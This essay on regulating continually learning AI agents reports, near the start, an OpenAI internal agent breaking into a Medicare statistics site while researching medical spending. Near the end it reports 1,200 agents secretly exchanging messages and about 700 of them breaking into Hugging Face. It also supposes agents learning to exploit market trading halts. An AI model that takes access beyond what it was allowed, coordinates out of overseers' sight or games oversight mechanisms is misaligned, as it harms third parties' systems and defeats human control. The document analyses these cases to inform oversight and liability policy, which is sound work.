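In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

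The government learned of this in September. The table divides the delay into its parts, using Australian dates.

| What had not yet happened | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recording the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI telling Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office hearing of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed a public tip-off address that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI said it had meant to give a full account after completing its investigation, and accepted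 that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

Because the breach crossed between two organisations that shared no rules for their agents, only OpenAI knew which agent had got in and how, while only Services Australia could repair the website. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a security flaw that the agency could have fixed, and anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

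A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 15 days of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The first 54 days of the delay depended on how closely OpenAI monitored its agents, and the last nine on how the government handled the email.

Delays like these matter more when a fault can spread. If the number of systems that have learned a faulty behaviour doubles every week, one system becomes four or five after 15 days and 4,096 after 12 weeks, about how long OpenAI took to notify the agency. Nothing suggests that the Medicare agent passed on what it had done. But if a run like this is part of training and its result earns a reward, the update makes the behaviour more likely, so an investigator also needs to check whether the model learned from it.

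Companies have little incentive to report failures that nobody else has noticed. Before the breach became public, Reid and colleagues observed that the main AI incident databases record harms only once they are public, so they miss most of the faults that companies find internally. The breach has added to pressure for a dedicated AI safety law, which the Australian government may introduce in 2027.

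### Laws written for finished products

Most AI rules assume that a model is a finished product. Some laws apply only to models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that a smaller model, which these laws would not cover, might gain dangerous abilities through use.

Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, provide for systems that change once in use. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have them assessed before sale. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial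 if the provider set them out in advance and documented them in the original assessment. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. There is therefore little experience of how they work.

The United States has more experience with the same idea in medicine. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, covers automatic and manual updates,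 and updates that differ from one hospital to another. It recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

These plans are a legal form of bounded update. They suit a program that reads X-rays, because a manufacturer can describe its job and possible errors, but they suit a general-purpose agent much less. Reid and colleagues note that risk assessors already refuse to approve many agents because nobody can list everything the agents might do. Reid and colleagues suggest organisations might instead treat an agent like an apprentice, giving it more duties as evidence of good work builds up. But an agent faces no consequence comparable to the discipline an employer can impose on an apprentice.

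Each approved plan also covers only one product. In the faulty purchase, both agents could have stayed within their plans, because faster negotiation is the kind of improvement an owner would list. Probably neither agent would count as high-risk under the AI Act in any case.

Rules for general-purpose models may miss separate forks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A fork that uses 10²⁰ operations a day for learning would take about 90 years to reach it, even if regulators counted all its updates together.

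California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the developer. They must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so a model that changes a little every day might never have a version that clearly qualifies. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement suits learning systems better because it applies whether or not the developer releases anything.

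The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach seems to fall outside it. Even a report filed on time would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the agency in Canberra that could fix the website.

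### Who pays when users change the system

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability problem with a model that its developer has carefully trained not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally. The insurance agent's use of the model caused the harm, but the developer is far better able to detect and prevent it. With frozen models, the company that knows most about a model usually also controls what it can do. Continual learning gives some of that control to users, who mostly can't test what they have changed.

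A revised European directive on product liability, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires courts to consider its ability to keep learning. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. It is less clear whether an insurance agent who merely uses a learning system has modified it. Because the directive provides compensation only to individuals, it would not help the company that overpaid for servers.

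In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) propose dividing responsibility along the supply chain. Each company would answer for its own contribution, and contracts, certificates and independent audits would let the next company rely on that contribution. Users would have duties too, but this would not excuse developers. The paper also warns against making people responsible for systems they can't control. One example is a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over only when one of them says something on a list of warning signs.

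Dividing responsibility this way works when each fault belongs to one party in the chain. For the faulty purchase, the companies would need to agree, before their agents started trading, on a rule for harm that neither caused alone, such as an equal split.

### Periodic inspections and waiting periods

Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that governments shouldn't lock in safety rules now. If a model updates every day, the moment between training and release stops being meaningful, and rules built around it could entrench an outdated approach. If governments insist on evaluating developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

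If inspectors catch a fault at the next inspection, it will have gone undetected for half the interval between inspections on average, or about 15 days with monthly inspections and 45 with quarterly ones. Inspecting five leading developers monthly would take 60 inspections a year, which a government could manage, but inspecting the 500 private models in Chan's hypothetical that often would take 6,000. Periodic inspection therefore works best if learning stays with a few central developers.

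Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants more extensive rules now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. Governments could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates.

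The two proposals overlap, although they reflect different attitudes to regulation. Evaluators who work inside a company could track how a model changes, as Patel's inspections are meant to do, but from day to day. They could also examine internal systems that outsiders never see, and the systems that change most as they learn may remain internal.

Patel's objection applies more strongly to the waiting period, which starts when a model becomes "much stronger" than the last one. A model that improves slightly every day may never reach an obvious point where that happens. Regulators could start the period when the model's score on some measure of ability passes a set level, but they would have to keep the measure up to date.

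Patel is right that some rules become outdated, such as thresholds based on the computing power used in training. But his argument is much weaker against rules that don't depend on how a system learns. Duties to tell the victim of a break-in promptly, keep logs and maintain working off switches would make sense whether a model is frozen, has a memory or retrains every night.

Neither proposal addresses problems between ordinary companies' agents. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends combining controls on models, the systems built from them, the organisations that provide them, interactions between agents, and the cloud services they run on. Goemans and colleagues expect practical, legal and technical obstacles to all of these, some of which may prove insurmountable. Someone would also have to monitor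 each layer, and Wilf-Townsend notes that continuously monitoring every customer's version would raise serious privacy concerns.

### Designs for whole ecosystems

Other proposals would shape the environment in which agents interact. Some extend arrangements that already work elsewhere, but no one has used any of them to govern a large population of learning agents with many owners.

| Design | Already tried | Still a proposal |
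|---|---|---|
| Separate markets for agents | Simulations | A working agent economy |
| Shared identity | Website certificates, some payment schemes | Identity for agents across the open internet |
| Trading halts | Stock and futures exchanges | Halts across several agent platforms |
| Limits on swarm size | Caps that owners set on their own agents | A legal ban on large swarms |

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "sandbox economy", a market in which AI agents trade with one another. They expect present trends to produce one that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They prefer planned markets, with auctions to divide scarce resources and "mission economies" to direct agents towards shared goals. They suggest that each person's agents could start with the same budget of virtual currency, so that wealthy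 users don't dominate.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) addresses the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in a network of specialized agents, none of which is dangerous alone. It proposes market rules to limit what the network can do. Overseers would also map which agents influence which others, to find clusters with worrying combinations of skills.

A market that nothing can leave is safe but of little use to a company that needs servers. Once agents' decisions have effects outside the market, someone has to check what leaves it, and people doing this would have too much material to review, as other monitors do. Budgets that start equal would also diverge. If one agent gains 10% a round and another 5%, the first has about two and a half times as much after 20 rounds. Reid and colleagues suggest taxes, ceilings or resets to counter this, and report that nobody has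 deployed mission economies at scale.

**Shared identity.** The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but the open internet has no widely trusted body to issue them. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free certificates for secure connections. A similar service for agents would need money and an operator that rival companies trust. It would still miss agents whose owners don't want credentials. Linking every agent to a verified person would make it harder for one person to pose as a crowd, but it would also reduce privacy somewhat.

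**Trading halts.** American stock exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. In January 2016, China introduced a pause at 5% and a closure for the day at 7%, and each was triggered on two of the first four trading days. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the market closed, and the regulator abandoned the scheme within a week. Learning agents might discover the same tactic on their own. Reid and colleagues therefore want the triggers for agent markets kept secret, although agents that experience enough halts could work them out.

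A halt also stops the agents' actions without changing what they have learned. If their learned behavior caused the problem, it may return when the market reopens, so the owners need to use the pause to find and correct the fault. No single operator can halt a problem that spans several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it mistakenly stopped everyone's business.

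**Limits on swarm size.** Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms of agents because he thinks people must do the monitoring. He contrasts this with a Google DeepMind paper from September 2026 that predicts agents will monitor one another but describes how they will do it as an unsolved problem. A ban is simple and doesn't require anyone to understand how the agents learn, but it would have prohibited OpenAI's 10,000-agent proof.

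Counting agents is difficult. An owner could split a large swarm among several companies, or replace a hundred simple agents with one that does all their work. The Medicare breach needed only one agent. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July were supposed to be working alone, so officially each would have counted as a swarm of one. By Davenport's own account, they exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A limit on how many others each agent can affect would address the cause more directly, but an overseer could enforce it only after finding the undeclared links between agents.
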